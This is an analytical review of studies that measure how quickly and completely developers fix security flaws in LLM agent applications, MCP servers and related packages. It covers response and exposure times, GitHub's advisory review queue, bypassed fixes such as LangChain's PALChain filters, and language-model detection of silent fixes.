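In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues studied 50 popular open-source agent applications, including MetaGPT, which writes software, and LangChain, a framework for building agents. They searched GitHub for "llm agent", added projects from two curated lists, and removed duplicates, projects with fewer than 1,000 stars and anything that was not an agent application. They kept the 50 with the most stars from the remaining 123. After merging duplicates, they had 221 flaws from the CVE database, the projects' advisories and public issues.

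Developers had taken some action on 159 of these flaws. Response times ranged from 1 to 209 days. The mean was 30.3 days, but the median was 11, because a minority of slow cases raised the mean. A quarter of the 159 took 2 days or less, and three quarters took 50 days or less.

In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu analysed 50 GitHub advisories. Of these, 21 concerned applications built around a language model, such as chat interfaces and research assistants, and 29 concerned inference frameworks, programs such as llama.cpp and vLLM that run a model on the user's own hardware. The median time to fix was 41 days for applications and 398.5 days for frameworks, and the means were 234 and 504 days.

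The fix times reported for agent developers (within two weeks) and for the makers of inference frameworks (more than a year) cannot be compared because the two teams measured from different events. Shen and colleagues measured how long developers took to act on a report, which is roughly response time. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues measured from the release of a vulnerable version to the release of the patched one, which is exposure time. If a flaw goes unnoticed for a year and the developer fixes it the day after someone reports it, the fix time is 1 day by the first method and 366 days by the second.

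Gomez-Rangel and colleagues had good reason to use release dates. They wanted to avoid the publication dates of advisories and CVE records, which come after the patch, and release dates are public and easy to collect. But we cannot tell from their figures whether a developer was slow or a flaw took a long time to find. They attribute the longer times for frameworks partly to the difficulty of patching low-level code. That may be true, but exposure times are not evidence for it, since most of the 398.5 days could have passed before anyone reported a flaw.

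The team's assumption about when flaws were introduced also lengthens the figures. Many advisories give the version that fixed a flaw but not the one that introduced it, so the team assumed that these flaws had been present since the project's first public release, as in the 93-day figure for Claude Code. They did this for 5 of the 17 patched application flaws and 14 of the 29 patched framework flaws, so nearly half the framework figures are upper limits.

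The longest exposure time in the study, 2,340 days, shows how much this can matter. Neither llama.cpp nor vLLM existed before 2023, so the case must belong to the third framework, Amazon's SageMaker software kit for Python, first released in December 2017. This flaw adds about 65 days to the mean for frameworks. The median is much less sensitive to one extreme value, but it would also fall if the open-ended cases began later than assumed.

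One application flaw, in a project called onyx, had an exposure time of minus 107 days, which would mean that the patched version came out before the vulnerable one. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues suspect inconsistent version labels or backdated release information, and they sensibly left the case out. But the same kind of error can also produce a wrong positive figure, which would be harder to notice. When one flaw has an impossible exposure time, the dates of the other flaws in the same project are therefore worth rechecking.

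In measuring response times, Shen and colleagues do not specify which recorded date counts as the report. The date is clear for a flaw first described in a public issue, but if the finder reported it privately, the earliest visible date may be weeks after that report. They also stop counting at any mitigation, including a written warning to users, whether or not it worked. The 11-day median is best read as the time to a developer's first substantial action.

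### Flaws that are still open

Both studies calculated their averages from flaws that developers had dealt with, which makes developers look faster than they are. In Shen and colleagues' study, developers had taken no action on 62 flaws, 28% of the total. These flaws have no fix time, so the mean and median exclude them. A project could improve its average by fixing the easy flaws quickly and ignoring the rest.

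If a flaw is still unfixed when a study ends, statisticians call the case censored. The researcher knows only that the fix took longer than the period of observation. Leaving censored cases out makes the estimated time to fix too short. Counting them as fixed on the last day of the study also underestimates the time, though by less.

The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For flaws, it estimates the share still open after a given number of days. On each day when a fix arrives, the researcher divides the number of flaws fixed that day by the number still open and under observation just before. Multiplying the remaining fractions together gives the share still open:

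S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every day up to t on which a fix arrived

Here d is the number of fixes on that day and n is the number of flaws still open and under observation. A censored flaw counts in n only for as long as the researcher followed it.

Suppose a study follows five flaws. Developers fix three of them, after 2, 10 and 40 days. A fourth is reported late in the study and is still open when observation ends 20 days later. A fifth is still open after 60 days.

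| Day | Open and under observation | Fixed that day | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

The fourth flaw left the calculation on day 20, so only two remain on day 40. The estimated share of flaws still open first falls below half that day, so the median time to fix is 40 days. The median for the three fixed flaws alone is 10 days.

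The summary figures from Shen and colleagues allow a rough version of the same calculation. If all 221 flaws are ordered from the fastest fix to the slowest, with the 62 unfixed flaws at the end, the middle case is the 111th. Among the 159 fixed flaws, the 80th took 11 days to fix and roughly the 120th took 50. The median for all the flaws is therefore between 11 and 50 days, provided that the team followed the unfixed flaws for at least that long. If they followed some for a shorter time, the Kaplan–Meier median would move down towards 11 days but could not go below it.

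The full set has no 75th percentile because the case three quarters of the way along the list, the 166th, is one of the unfixed flaws. It has no mean either, because 62 of the values are unknown. Proportions are more useful here. Developers had acted on 60% of the flaws within 60 days and on another 12% later, and had done nothing about the remaining 28% when the study ended.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that a censored flaw is as likely to be fixed later as the others that are still open. This is reasonable for a flaw reported a week before data collection ended, but not for one that the developer has refused to fix. The 62 unfixed cases probably include both. In 10 of them, developers admitted some risk and took no action. The other 52 are categorized as "no response", which combines reports that developers ignored with reports that they disputed. It would be better to count refusals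 separately, as flaws that may never be fixed, and apply the method to the rest.

### Response times for MCP servers

Shi and colleagues report that maintainers had fixed 41 of the 53 flaws they studied in MCP servers, in an average of 37.3 days. The other 12 had been public and unfixed for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. Shi and colleagues call this second figure "exposure time", but it is an average of censored values, because those flaws were still unfixed.

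The two averages together give a minimum for the mean time to fix all 53 flaws. If maintainers had fixed the 12 open flaws on the last day of the study, the mean would have been (41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3) / 53, or about 50 days. The true mean must be higher, so the published 37.3 days is at least a quarter too low for the whole set.

Shi and colleagues took their categories of developer reaction from Shen and colleagues, who set the threshold between high and low priority at 60 days. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold is a judgement, but sharing it makes the two sets easier to compare.

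| Developer's reaction | Agent applications (Shen and colleagues) | MCP servers (Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Action within 60 days | 133 (60.2%) | 33 (62.3%) |
| Action after more than 60 days | 26 (11.8%) | 8 (15.1%) |
| Reply but no action | 10 (4.5%) | 9 (17.0%) |
| No response | 52 (23.5%) | 3 (5.7%) |
| Total | 221 | 53 |

The share of flaws that maintainers acted on within 60 days is almost the same in both sets. The sets differ more in the unfixed flaws, where maintainers of MCP servers replied more often. But the MCP set has only 12 unfixed cases, all from fairly popular servers or CVE records, so they are weak evidence about MCP maintainers in general.

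The intervals measured are not quite the same here either. Shi and colleagues measure from the earliest public report to the fixing commit, which may come some time before a release that users can install. That starting point works for public issues, but when the finder reported a flaw privately, the first public document is often the advisory, and by then the fix usually exists. The measured interval is then about zero, or even negative, however long the maintainer took to fix the flaw after the private report. Depending on how many of the 41 fixed flaws were reported this way, they could change the average considerably, so a separate figure for flaws first reported in public issues would be more informative.

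### GitHub's review queue

Segal and colleagues measured the review lag, which delays GitHub's alerts, for most of the reviewed advisories in the database. They counted from the date a project published the advisory on its own page or, if the advisory came through the National Vulnerability Database, from its publication date there.

From July 2022 to August 2025, GitHub took a median of 0.4 days to review advisories from project pages and reviewed 70% of them within a day. The team weighted a more recent group by month, after which it consisted mostly of advisories from 2026. In that group, the median was 6.0 days, and GitHub reviewed 21% within a day. For advisories that came through the NVD, the median rose from 1.1 to 7.4 days.

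Reviews kept pace with publications until about April 2026. A queue then formed on both routes, and GitHub worked through it roughly in order of arrival, often reviewing several weeks' worth of advisories in a burst. For advisories from project pages, the monthly median wait for review rose from 0.4 days in January to 5.7 in May, 29.3 in July and 41.4 in September.

The paper assigns the September figure to advisories published in that month. But the team collected its data on 23 September, so an advisory that a project published in September and GitHub had already reviewed could have waited at most 23 days. The months are probably those in which the entries appeared in GitHub's central database. On this route, an entry appears there when GitHub reviews the advisory, so anyone who measures from the date of the database entry instead of the date of the project's own advisory will find a review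 lag of zero and miss the queue.

Segal and colleagues studied only reviewed advisories, so they left out those still awaiting review on 23 September. Omitting these censored cases makes the recent delays look shorter than they were.

GitHub's own account supports the view that advisories wait in a queue for review. *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports that GitHub's staff published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, more than five times the usual monthly number, and still fell behind. They had been missing their own targets since mid-April. Projects on GitHub received about 550 private vulnerability reports a week in January and more than 3,000 a week for most of May, while repository advisories rose from about 650 to more than 5,000 a week. GitHub says a growing share of advisories also need research, for example because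 it's unclear which package or versions they concern.

Developers can do little to shorten this delay beyond writing complete advisories. A study that uses GitHub's review date as its endpoint would therefore show almost every project slowing down in the summer of 2026, including those whose response times had not changed.

### Fixes credited to AI agents

Segal and colleagues also compared the review lag for fixes that AI coding agents had helped write. They looked for traces of agents in the commits that advisories cite, such as a line in the commit message naming Claude as co-author, or an agent's account as the author. They found 448 advisories with direct credits like these, 306 of which named Claude. Another 21 cited a commit that had only added instructions or settings for an agent, which is much weaker evidence that an agent worked on the fix. Both groups together made up 4.1% of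 the advisories published in 2026 up to September, compared with 1.0% in 2025. The real share is probably higher, because many people use an agent without crediting it.

GitHub reviewed these advisories no faster than others. On the project route, the median lag was 7.4 days, against 6.0 for other advisories from the same months. The means across both routes were 21.95 and 19.45 days, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about 2 days faster to 7 days slower. Because the queue grew quickly, the month of publication is a rather coarse control. When the team compared advisories from the same week, GitHub reviewed those crediting an agent slightly more slowly on the project route, with a median of 7.4 days against 5.3. There was no clear difference on the NVD route.

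A comparison with the older advisories gives the opposite impression. Their mean review lag was 35.23 days, about 13 days longer than for the fixes credited to agents. Part of this gap comes from the route. Only 44.3% of the older advisories came from project pages, compared with 82.5% of the agent group, and the NVD route was slower on average. The overall mean is a weighted sum of the means for the two routes:

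0.443 × 23.79 + 0.557 × 44.34 = 35.23 days

If the older advisories had arrived by the two routes in the same proportions as the agent group, with no change in the speed of either route, their mean would have been:

0.825 × 23.79 + 0.175 × 44.34 = 27.39 days

The route therefore accounts for 7.84 days of the gap. The remaining 5.44 days come from a few extreme cases among the older advisories, one of which waited 2,319 days for review. When Segal and colleagues capped every lag at 91.9 days, the longest in the agent group, the older advisories' mean fell to 8.25 days, well below the agent group's. The medians had already shown that a typical older advisory had a much shorter wait.

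This comparison does not test whether agents help developers fix flaws sooner. Review lag begins after the developer has published the advisory, so it excludes any time an agent saved in writing the code. Testing this would require the dates of the original reports. Segal and colleagues suggest that agents may have contributed to the queue by making changes easier to prepare, but they did not measure this, and GitHub's figures show only that the volume rose.

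### How long users take to install a fix

How quickly a fix reaches users depends heavily on how they get the software. Claude Code updates itself by default, so most users received the fix for CVE-2025-55284 without doing anything. Anthropic later withdrew all versions before 1.0.24 and forced their users to update. According to the CVE record, published in August, no current users were still affected by then. The 80-day delay in publication was therefore less harmful than it looks, although Anthropic is the only source for this and has published no figures on how quickly the update spread.

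Some fixes reach users only after another product adopts them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied five sandbox products for running code written by AI, most of which build on an isolation engine from another project. Even if the engine's developers release a patch on the day of the advisory, users don't get it until the sandbox's maker adopts the new version. By default, daytona installs a recent version of its engine, runc, that includes all the fixes from the study period. The arrakis sandbox had last changed the version of its engine, Cloud Hypervisor, in February 2025, more than 15 months before the study. In the version of e2b that customers run themselves, the default copy of its engine, Firecracker, had not changed for 399 days, and outsiders can't see which version e2b's own cloud service uses. An old engine lacks any fix that its maintainers have not carried back to that version, though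 it is not necessarily vulnerable to every flaw found later, because some flaws enter the code after its release.

Updates arrive most slowly where somebody has to install them by hand. Many organisations run Flowise, an open-source program for building agents, on their own servers. In September 2025 its developers released version 3.0.6 to fix CVE-2025-59528, a flaw of the highest possible severity that let an attacker run code on the server. SecurityWeek reports that the security company VulnCheck saw the first attempts to exploit it more than six months later. VulnCheck also counted between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise servers reachable over the internet.

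These figures show that attackers thought unpatched servers were worth looking for, but they do not give an uptake rate. *The Disclosure Vacuum Is a Remediation Vacuum in Disguise* (Münch, 2026) states that all 12,000 to 15,000 servers were still running unpatched versions, but SecurityWeek says it was unclear how many of them were vulnerable. To measure uptake, someone would have to record which version each server was running and repeat the count over the months after the release.

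## Measuring how completely flaws are fixed

A fix is incomplete if attackers can still exploit the vulnerability in some way afterward, even if the fix reaches every user within days. The advisory will usually still name a patched version, because the developer believed the fix worked. To find out whether it did, researchers either test the fix themselves or wait for someone else to bypass it.

### Four ways to check a fix

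If the source code is public, a researcher can compare the code before and after a fix, which often shows whether the programmer corrected the mistake or only blocked the input described in the report. But researchers notice only the gaps they think to look for, and the work is slow. In Shi and colleagues' set of MCP servers, the average fix changed 203.6 lines across 5.5 functions and 3.3 files.

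Many reports include a test case, a short program that exploits the flaw. A researcher can run it against the old version, where it should succeed, and the patched version, where it should fail. In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale for JavaScript packages that run on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. They covered code injection, command injection, path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) and prototype pollution (altering the template that JavaScript objects share). A language model wrote a test case where no advisory supplied one. A test case can appear to succeed without exploiting the flaw, for example by creating the file that should prove the attack worked, so the team checked that the package caused the effect. They inspected 100 of the test cases that had passed all their checks and found all 100 valid.

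The team had a patched version for 947 advisories. The patched version blocked the test case for 812 of them and failed to block it for 94. The other 41 patched versions would not install or were no longer available. About one in ten of the patches the team could test therefore failed, though some of these failures have causes other than a faulty fix, such as an advisory that lists the wrong version. The team then reran the 94 test cases on the newest release of each package. Two packages, with more than 980,000 and 500,000 downloads a week, were still exploitable, although every advisory for them listed the newest release as safe.

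A patch that passes this test may still fail against a slightly different attack, and Afonso and colleagues say their result applies only to the attack they tried. They also excluded 74 advisories in which a package produces something unsafe but the harm occurs in another program that uses it, because testing the package alone can't show whether those fixes work.

A third check is to look for the same error elsewhere in the code, because programmers repeat their mistakes. For example, OSV's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) lists two functions in one module of the LangChain framework that ran code from a language model without checking it, so fixing only one would have left the other open. Afonso and colleagues found 78 advisories that needed more than one entry in their benchmark, typically because an attacker could reach the flaw through several functions, and they tested the patch separately for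 each. Searching the code works well for copied lines, but it can easily miss the same mistake if it is written differently or is in a library the project uses.

The last check is to watch for later advisories that report a bypass of the fix. This takes little effort and works even for closed products such as Claude Code, but it depends on somebody looking for a bypass and publishing what they find. If no later advisory appears, the fix may be complete, or nobody may have examined the program since. Recent fixes also look more complete than old ones because people have had less time to find bypasses.

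### Six kinds of mitigation

Shen and colleagues examined 159 flaws that developers of popular agent applications had acted on, and sorted the developers' responses into six strategies.

| Strategy | What the developer does | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | Filters out unsafe input or code | 93 |
| Replacement | Rewrites the risky code in a safer way | 34 |
| Security notice | Warns users in the code, the documentation or the running program | 25 |
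| Feature removal | Deletes the risky feature | 13 |
| Move to an experimental package | Relocates the code and disclaims responsibility for its security | 12 |
| Isolation | Runs the risky function in a container or similar enclosure | 2 |

The numbers add up to 179 because developers sometimes combined strategies. Filters are popular because a programmer can often add one in a few lines without changing the rest of the program. Isolation is much rarer. Shen and colleagues point out that a service with millions of users can't easily start a new container for each session, and that a container is little help if the agent's job is to change a real database.

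The team judged that 116 of the 159 mitigations (73.0%) worked and that 43 left the flaw exploitable. In 24 of the 43 failures, the developer had added a filter that attackers could bypass. In another 17, the developer had only issued a notice or moved the code to an experimental package. Neither step changes the code that an attacker exploits, so these 17 failures are weak evidence of how well developers write fixes. The filters are better evidence, and about a quarter of the flaws that received one (24 of 93) remained exploitable.

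Failed mitigations were concentrated in flaws where a tool acts on a language model's output without proper checks. Of the 221 flaws the team studied, 52 were of this kind, and 24 of those (46%) received a mitigation that failed, compared with 19 of the other 169 (11%). A web form that expects a date can reject everything else, but a tool that runs whatever code the model writes has to accept a wide range of input. Any filter strict enough to be safe would also block much of what users want the tool to do.

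Shen and colleagues classified the outcomes by hand. Their best category, "no longer exploitable", means that no attacker can exploit the flaw under any circumstances. None of the four checks can prove that, so it is safer to take the label to mean that the team knew of no way around the fix.

### Counting a correctly configured system as fixed

The 116 successes include 12 flaws that remain exploitable unless the user follows the developer's instructions for a secure configuration. Counting these as unfixed would reduce the number of successes to 104.

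| What counts as fixed | Flaws | Share of the 159 attempted | Share of all 221 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only flaws that are no longer exploitable | 104 | 65.4% | 47.1% |
| Also flaws that are safe if configured correctly | 116 | 73.0% | 52.5% |

Whether to count these flaws as fixed depends on the default settings. If the program is safe when installed and a user has to switch on the dangerous feature, it is reasonable to call the flaw fixed. If the program is unsafe until the user changes a setting, many users will never change it, and under the CVE Program's guidance the default would still count as a vulnerability. Shen and colleagues do not divide the 12 cases this way, but they doubt that many users know enough about security to configure such tools properly. That is a reason to prefer the lower figure, or at least to report both.

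The 73.0% figure is also inconsistent. If a developer only issues a security notice, such as "run this only in a sandbox", the flaw normally counts as still exploitable, but if the developer adds a setting and tells users to switch it on, the flaw can count as fixed. In both cases, users are safe only if they read and follow the instructions. The setting is better because it gives users a protection that works, but a study could report quite different success rates for two developers whose users are equally exposed.

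Shi and colleagues classified 41 repairs to MCP servers by the same strategies and found that 37 worked (90.2%) and 4 did not. They recorded 19 replacements, 17 filters, 3 removed features and 2 cases of isolation, but no notices or moves to experimental packages. The absence of notices and moves accounts for part of the difference from Shen and colleagues' results. Without the 17 failures that relied on them, the failure rate for agent applications drops from 27% to 18%. The remaining gap could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the MCP failure rate runs from about 4% to 23% with only 41 repairs. Most of the MCP repairs are also recent, so fewer people have tried to break them.

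### PALChain's filters

LangChain's PALChain module shows how several versions can be labelled "fixed" without the flaw ever being fixed. A user asks a mathematical question in ordinary language, a language model writes Python code to answer it, and PALChain runs the code. At first, PALChain did not check the code, so anyone who could influence the question could run commands on the computer. The flaw became public as CVE-2023-36258, which GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) dates to 3 July 2023.

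LangChain's developers responded with a filter that analysed the structure of the generated code and, in its strict setting, rejected import statements and calls to four named functions. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-98* (2023) lists version 0.0.247 as the release that fixed the flaw, while Snyk (2023) lists 0.0.236 for a closely related record. The earlier release may have added the filter, and the later one may have removed PALChain from LangChain's main package.

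That removal began on 21 July with *remove CVEs* (Chase, 2023), a code change in which LangChain's co-founder copied all the code with CVE records into a separate experimental package. In the description, he promised "Zero changes to functionality" and listed two PALChain vulnerabilities among those the change addresses. LangChain explained on GitHub that the move would clear the main package of CVEs, and gave users a week to switch before it deleted the old copy. On 31 July, LangChain (2023) announced the result in a blog post titled "Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental".

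The move helped programmers who installed only the main package, because they no longer received the risky code. But those who used PALChain and followed the migration guide got the same code under a new name. GitLab and OSV list CVE-2023-36258 under the main package, so a scanner that relied on those entries would have stopped warning these users even though their risk had not changed.

LangChain's *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*, probably from late August, added a warning that the module's protections "will not deter sophisticated attackers" and do not replace a proper sandbox. On 1 September, researchers from the security company Palo Alto Networks reported a way around the filter using a Python function it did not block. LangChain put a warning on the experimental package's download page the next day and later extended the list of forbidden functions. GitLab's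 *CVE-2023-44467* (2023), dated 9 October, describes the flaw as a bypass of the fix for CVE-2023-36258.

Researchers then found more omissions, and in February 2024 LangChain added another group of forbidden names. The contributor had presented the change as a fix, but Shen and colleagues quote a maintainer who retitled it because he did not think LangChain could claim that. He wrote that filters that list what is forbidden are "impossible to guarantee". In LangChain's commit history, the new title describes the change only as a way to "enhance protection", and the description refers to blocking "some ways" to exploit the bug.

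The vulnerability databases do not reflect this caution. GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) lists the experimental package as affected before version 0.0.52, so anyone who reads only the version range will assume 0.0.52 is safe. LangChain's reference page for the module, *pal_chain*, describes the module as vulnerable to arbitrary code execution and links to the original report.

A filter that allowed only listed operations would have been much easier to defend, because it would have blocked anything the programmers had not thought of. For PALChain, that might have meant allowing arithmetic and little else. Shen and colleagues argue that agent developers resist such filters because their products compete on how many different tasks they can handle. They present the experimental package as the compromise LangChain reached after the repeated bypasses, but LangChain's own dates show that the move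 came six weeks before Palo Alto Networks reported its bypass.

The four checks would have given different answers about these fixes. The first filter would probably have passed a rerun of the original test case, since it blocked the obvious attacks. A Python expert reading the code would have had good reason to doubt a list of four functions. Waiting for advisories would have worked, but slowly, since the advisory for the first bypass came 98 days after the original one and the next came 140 days after that. A study that ended in December 2023 would have found no sign in the advisories that the October fix had failed.

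Counting CVE records would exaggerate the number of failed fixes. Tenable's *CVE-2023-36188* (2023) links to the same public report as CVE-2023-36258, and CVE-2023-36095, published in August 2023, appears to describe the same flaw. PALChain has at least five CVE records, but only two of them concern a bypass of an earlier fix.

The version numbers can also cause mistakes. The October advisory gives 0.0.306 as the fixed version, but that number belongs to LangChain's main package. The experimental package had only reached 0.0.51 by February 2024, so a program that checked its releases against 0.0.306 would have marked every one up to then as vulnerable.

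### The disputed Markdownify patch

The web-page converter in Shi and colleagues' main example is Markdownify, an MCP server that was vulnerable to server-side request forgery. An attacker could get the server to fetch pages that only it could reach, such as those on a company's internal network. NVD's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) links to a patch. According to Shi and colleagues, the patch accepts only ordinary web addresses and rejects those on private networks. When Snyk's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) appeared on 28 May, the patch was in the project's code but not yet in a release.

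A user objected that the check was minimal and that attackers could bypass it in the same ways they could bypass the upstream project's check. Shi and colleagues cite this exchange as their reason for writing "mitigation" instead of "fix".

The user, who had read the patch, was right. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65512* (2025), published on 10 December, describes two ways round the restriction on private addresses, and Snyk's entry for the new flaw (2025) identifies it as a bypass of CVE-2025-5276. One problem was that the server did not recheck the address after a redirect. A researcher who relied on advisories would have had to wait more than six months to learn that the fix was incomplete.

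It is unclear whether the bypass has been fixed. Snyk lists no fixed version, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-50494 · Unknown · Markdownify-Mcp* (2025) recommends 0.0.3. The official record lists versions 0.0.2 and earlier as affected, and Positive Technologies may have assumed that the next version was safe.

Many studies would also miss the connection between the two flaws, because GitHub's entry for the bypass (2025) is unreviewed and lists no package or affected versions. A program that searches reviewed advisories for repeated flaws in the same package would find only the original flaw and count its patch as a success.

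### Repeated flaws in the same package

Afonso and colleagues used their benchmark to measure how often a type of flaw returns. They count an advisory as a recurrence if it concerns the same package and weakness class as an earlier one and affects a version released after the earlier flaw was patched. The earlier patch must also have blocked its own test case, which excludes the most obvious failures. The flaws can be in different code, so two path traversal flaws in unrelated features of one program qualify.

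Until 2024, recurrences made up 1% to 10% of each year's advisories. The share rose to 14% in 2025 and 45% (125 of 278 advisories) in 2026, up to July. OpenClaw, which has had unusually many advisories for reasons beyond the quality of its fixes, accounted for 50 of the 125. Without it, the 2026 share was still 34%.

Recurrences follow the previous advisory much sooner in AI agents and tools than in other libraries. Since the start of 2025, the benchmark has recorded 61 recurrences in AI agents and tools. They came a median of 11 days after the previous advisory of the same class, and 80% came within a month. For 42 recurrences in other libraries, the median was 2.8 years.

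The 11-day median mostly describes OpenClaw, so it doesn't show that agent developers in general write poor fixes that somebody breaks within days. Afonso and colleagues left out nine recurrences whose previous advisory came out on the same day or later. Even if all nine were OpenClaw's, the project would still account for 41 of the 61 recurrences used to calculate the median.

Any project with as many advisories as OpenClaw in the same period would have had short gaps between them, however good its fixes were. OpenClaw's 56 advisories all date from the first seven months of 2026, a period of 212 days, and the benchmark covers four classes of flaw. The gaps between advisories in one class can therefore total at most 212 days, and those in all four classes at most 848. Dividing 848 days by 50 recurrences gives an average gap of at most 17 days, or 21 days if only 41 recurrences are counted.

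The way a project releases its fixes also affects the count. Suppose an auditor reports ten old path traversal flaws in a week. If the developer fixes them all in one release, the benchmark counts no recurrences, because no version released after the first patch contains any of the others. Releasing each fix as soon as it is ready protects users sooner but makes the developer look worse. Each of the nine remaining flaws then affects a version released after an earlier patch, so the benchmark counts nine recurrences.

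### Poor fixes or concentrated audits

The alternative explanation is that people have been searching these packages more closely, and the evidence for this is good in the established libraries. Of the 25 recurrences there that came more than a year after the previous advisory, 20 appeared between February and May 2026, following advisories from 2019 to 2023. Old fixes in separate projects are unlikely to have begun failing in the same four months by coincidence. More likely, somebody had started looking for flaws. Two libraries, handlebars and vm2, each received five advisories within four days, which also suggests an audit. Afonso and colleagues mention one AI-assisted campaign that reported thousands of unknown flaws in JavaScript and TypeScript projects, mainly code injection and prototype pollution.

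The evidence for agent tools is weaker on both sides. Popular new agents attract many security researchers, which alone could produce a rapid series of advisories. But Shen and colleagues' results and the history of PALChain show that fixes for agent tools do fail, often because a filter was too narrow. Developers may also be adding new code with the same mistake, perhaps with the help of coding agents. Afonso and colleagues cannot test this well. Of the 245 advisories from 2026 whose patches they could measure, only 12 had a patch that openly credited an AI system.

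A poor fix can also leave a flaw that a concentrated audit later finds. Palo Alto Networks' researchers, for example, examined PALChain closely and found an incomplete fix. It is therefore more useful to compare three possible origins of the later flaw.

| Evidence | Incomplete fix | Old flaw elsewhere in the code | New code with the same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The operation that the earlier fix was meant to protect | A different operation | Usually a different operation |
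| First affected version | Usually before the earlier fix | Before the earlier fix | After the earlier fix |
| Variations of the earlier attack | At least one still works after the fix | None works on the operation already fixed | None works on the operation already fixed |

Researchers could start by comparing where the earlier and recurring flaws occur. For 1,240 advisories, the benchmark already records where the attacker's input enters the package and which dangerous operation it reaches. If a recurrence reaches the same operation as the earlier flaw, the fix was probably incomplete. If it reaches an operation in an unrelated part of the program, the fix may have been sound, although the developer could perhaps have found the other flaw by searching for similar code.

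The first affected version is harder to establish, because advisories often omit it. A researcher can find it by running the later test case against successively older releases until the test case stops working. Afonso and colleagues also plan to test patches against variations of the original attack, which would reveal incomplete fixes before anyone publishes a bypass.

To measure the effect of audits, researchers would need to know who reported each flaw and when. Ten reports from one finder in a week, covering several classes of flaw, would point to an audit. If someone reported a second flaw before the developer released the fix for the first, that would also point to an audit, because the report could not have been a response to the fix. Advisories often credit the finder, but the dates of private reports are rarely public.

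## Fixes released without an advisory

The measures described so far all start from a published report or advisory. A developer can also fix a flaw without mentioning security in an advisory or release note. Most datasets miss these silent fixes, but researchers can find some of them in the changed code, which still has to reach users.

### Comparing releases with advisories

When a project's source code is public, a researcher can list its releases and commits, set aside those that an advisory or a security note already explains, and read the rest. A new check on file names, a stricter permission rule or a change to a function that has had flaws before may be a security fix. The researcher can confirm this by running a test case against the versions before and after the change.

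For closed products, researchers have to compare the published packages, as Datadog's researchers did with Claude Code. They had discovered the flaw themselves, so they knew which part of the program to examine. Someone without that knowledge has to check every difference between two releases, which is a lot of work for a product updated as often as Claude Code.

A fix may also look silent only because its advisory is late. The CVE record for Claude Code's overly broad list of permitted commands came 80 days after the fix. Anyone comparing releases with advisories should wait a few months before calling a fix silent, and should give the date of the comparison.

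Studies also define "silent" fixes differently. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, followed 832 flaws in Maven, the main collection of Java packages, and classed 361 of the fixes (43%) as silent because the fixing commit had no link to a public discussion or other information about the vulnerability. All 361 flaws have CVE records, so these fixes were mostly announced late. Guidelines for coordinated disclosure recommend not mentioning the vulnerability in the commit message, so that attackers don't learn of it before users can update.

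In the same study, 51 of the 257 repositories had fixed some flaws silently and others openly. Those 51 accounted for 59% of all the flaws, which is a reason not to label whole projects as open or secretive.

### Automatic detection

Reading every commit in a large project takes too long, so researchers have trained language models to pick out the security fixes. The largest recent test is *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* by Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026). They combined 20 datasets containing more than 180,000 commits and trained 270 models, the largest with 80 billion parameters.

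Earlier studies had reported good results for their detectors, and Loose and colleagues wanted to know whether the models recognised a fix from the code or just from the programmer's description of it. The table gives their results for CodeBERT, a small model that many earlier studies used. The F1 score combines the share of real fixes that the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

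| What the model could read | F1, projects partly seen in training | F1, unfamiliar projects | Fixes missed in unfamiliar projects at a 0.5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message and code | 0.88 | 0.76 | 69% |
| Commit message only | 0.86 | 0.77 | 67% |
| Code only | 0.64 | 0.53 | 99% |

The commit message alone was almost as useful as the whole commit for identifying security fixes. This makes silent fixes harder to find, because their messages usually omit the words that identify a security fix. Larger models did better on code alone, but every one trained in the study still missed at least 80% of the fixes when false alarms were limited to 0.5% of harmless commits.

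That limit is strict because security fixes are rare. Suppose a project has 10,000 commits, 50 of which are security fixes. A detector that finds 20% of the fixes and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other commits will produce 10 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. A researcher can easily read those 60 commits and identify the 10 fixes, but would miss the other 40. The result could prove that a developer makes silent fixes without showing how many.

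Higher published figures often look less impressive when applied to the same project. Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to Agents*, gave GPT-4o tools for examining a commit step by step. When it called a commit a security fix, it was right 86.15% of the time, and it wrongly flagged 14.4% of the commits that were not security fixes. Their source dataset contains about one security fix for every two other commits, far more than an ordinary project does. Among the 10,000 commits above, that error rate would produce more than 1,400 false alarms. Even if the agent found all 50 fixes, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

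Han and colleagues got their best overall results with another method, which gave the model the commit message and, where one existed, the flaw's CVE number and weakness category. A CVE number already identifies a commit as a security fix, so this result has little bearing on fixes without one.

Powerful models can also remember past fixes. Loose and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, shown only a code change and given no web access, repeatedly named the correct CVE or commit, probably because it had seen those fixes or their advisories during training. They published no scores for models of this class, so their figures are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do with a new silent fix. Their tests also mainly covered C and C++, while many agent tools are written in Python or JavaScript.

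Access to the rest of the program should help models identify security fixes. The team examined 50 fixes that its largest model had missed, all from a set with CVE records, and found no decisive evidence in the changed lines of 54% of them. For example, the programmer might have added a check in one function to prevent a failure in another. Giving the models more of the surrounding code did not reliably improve their results, but an agent that searches for the code it needs may do better.

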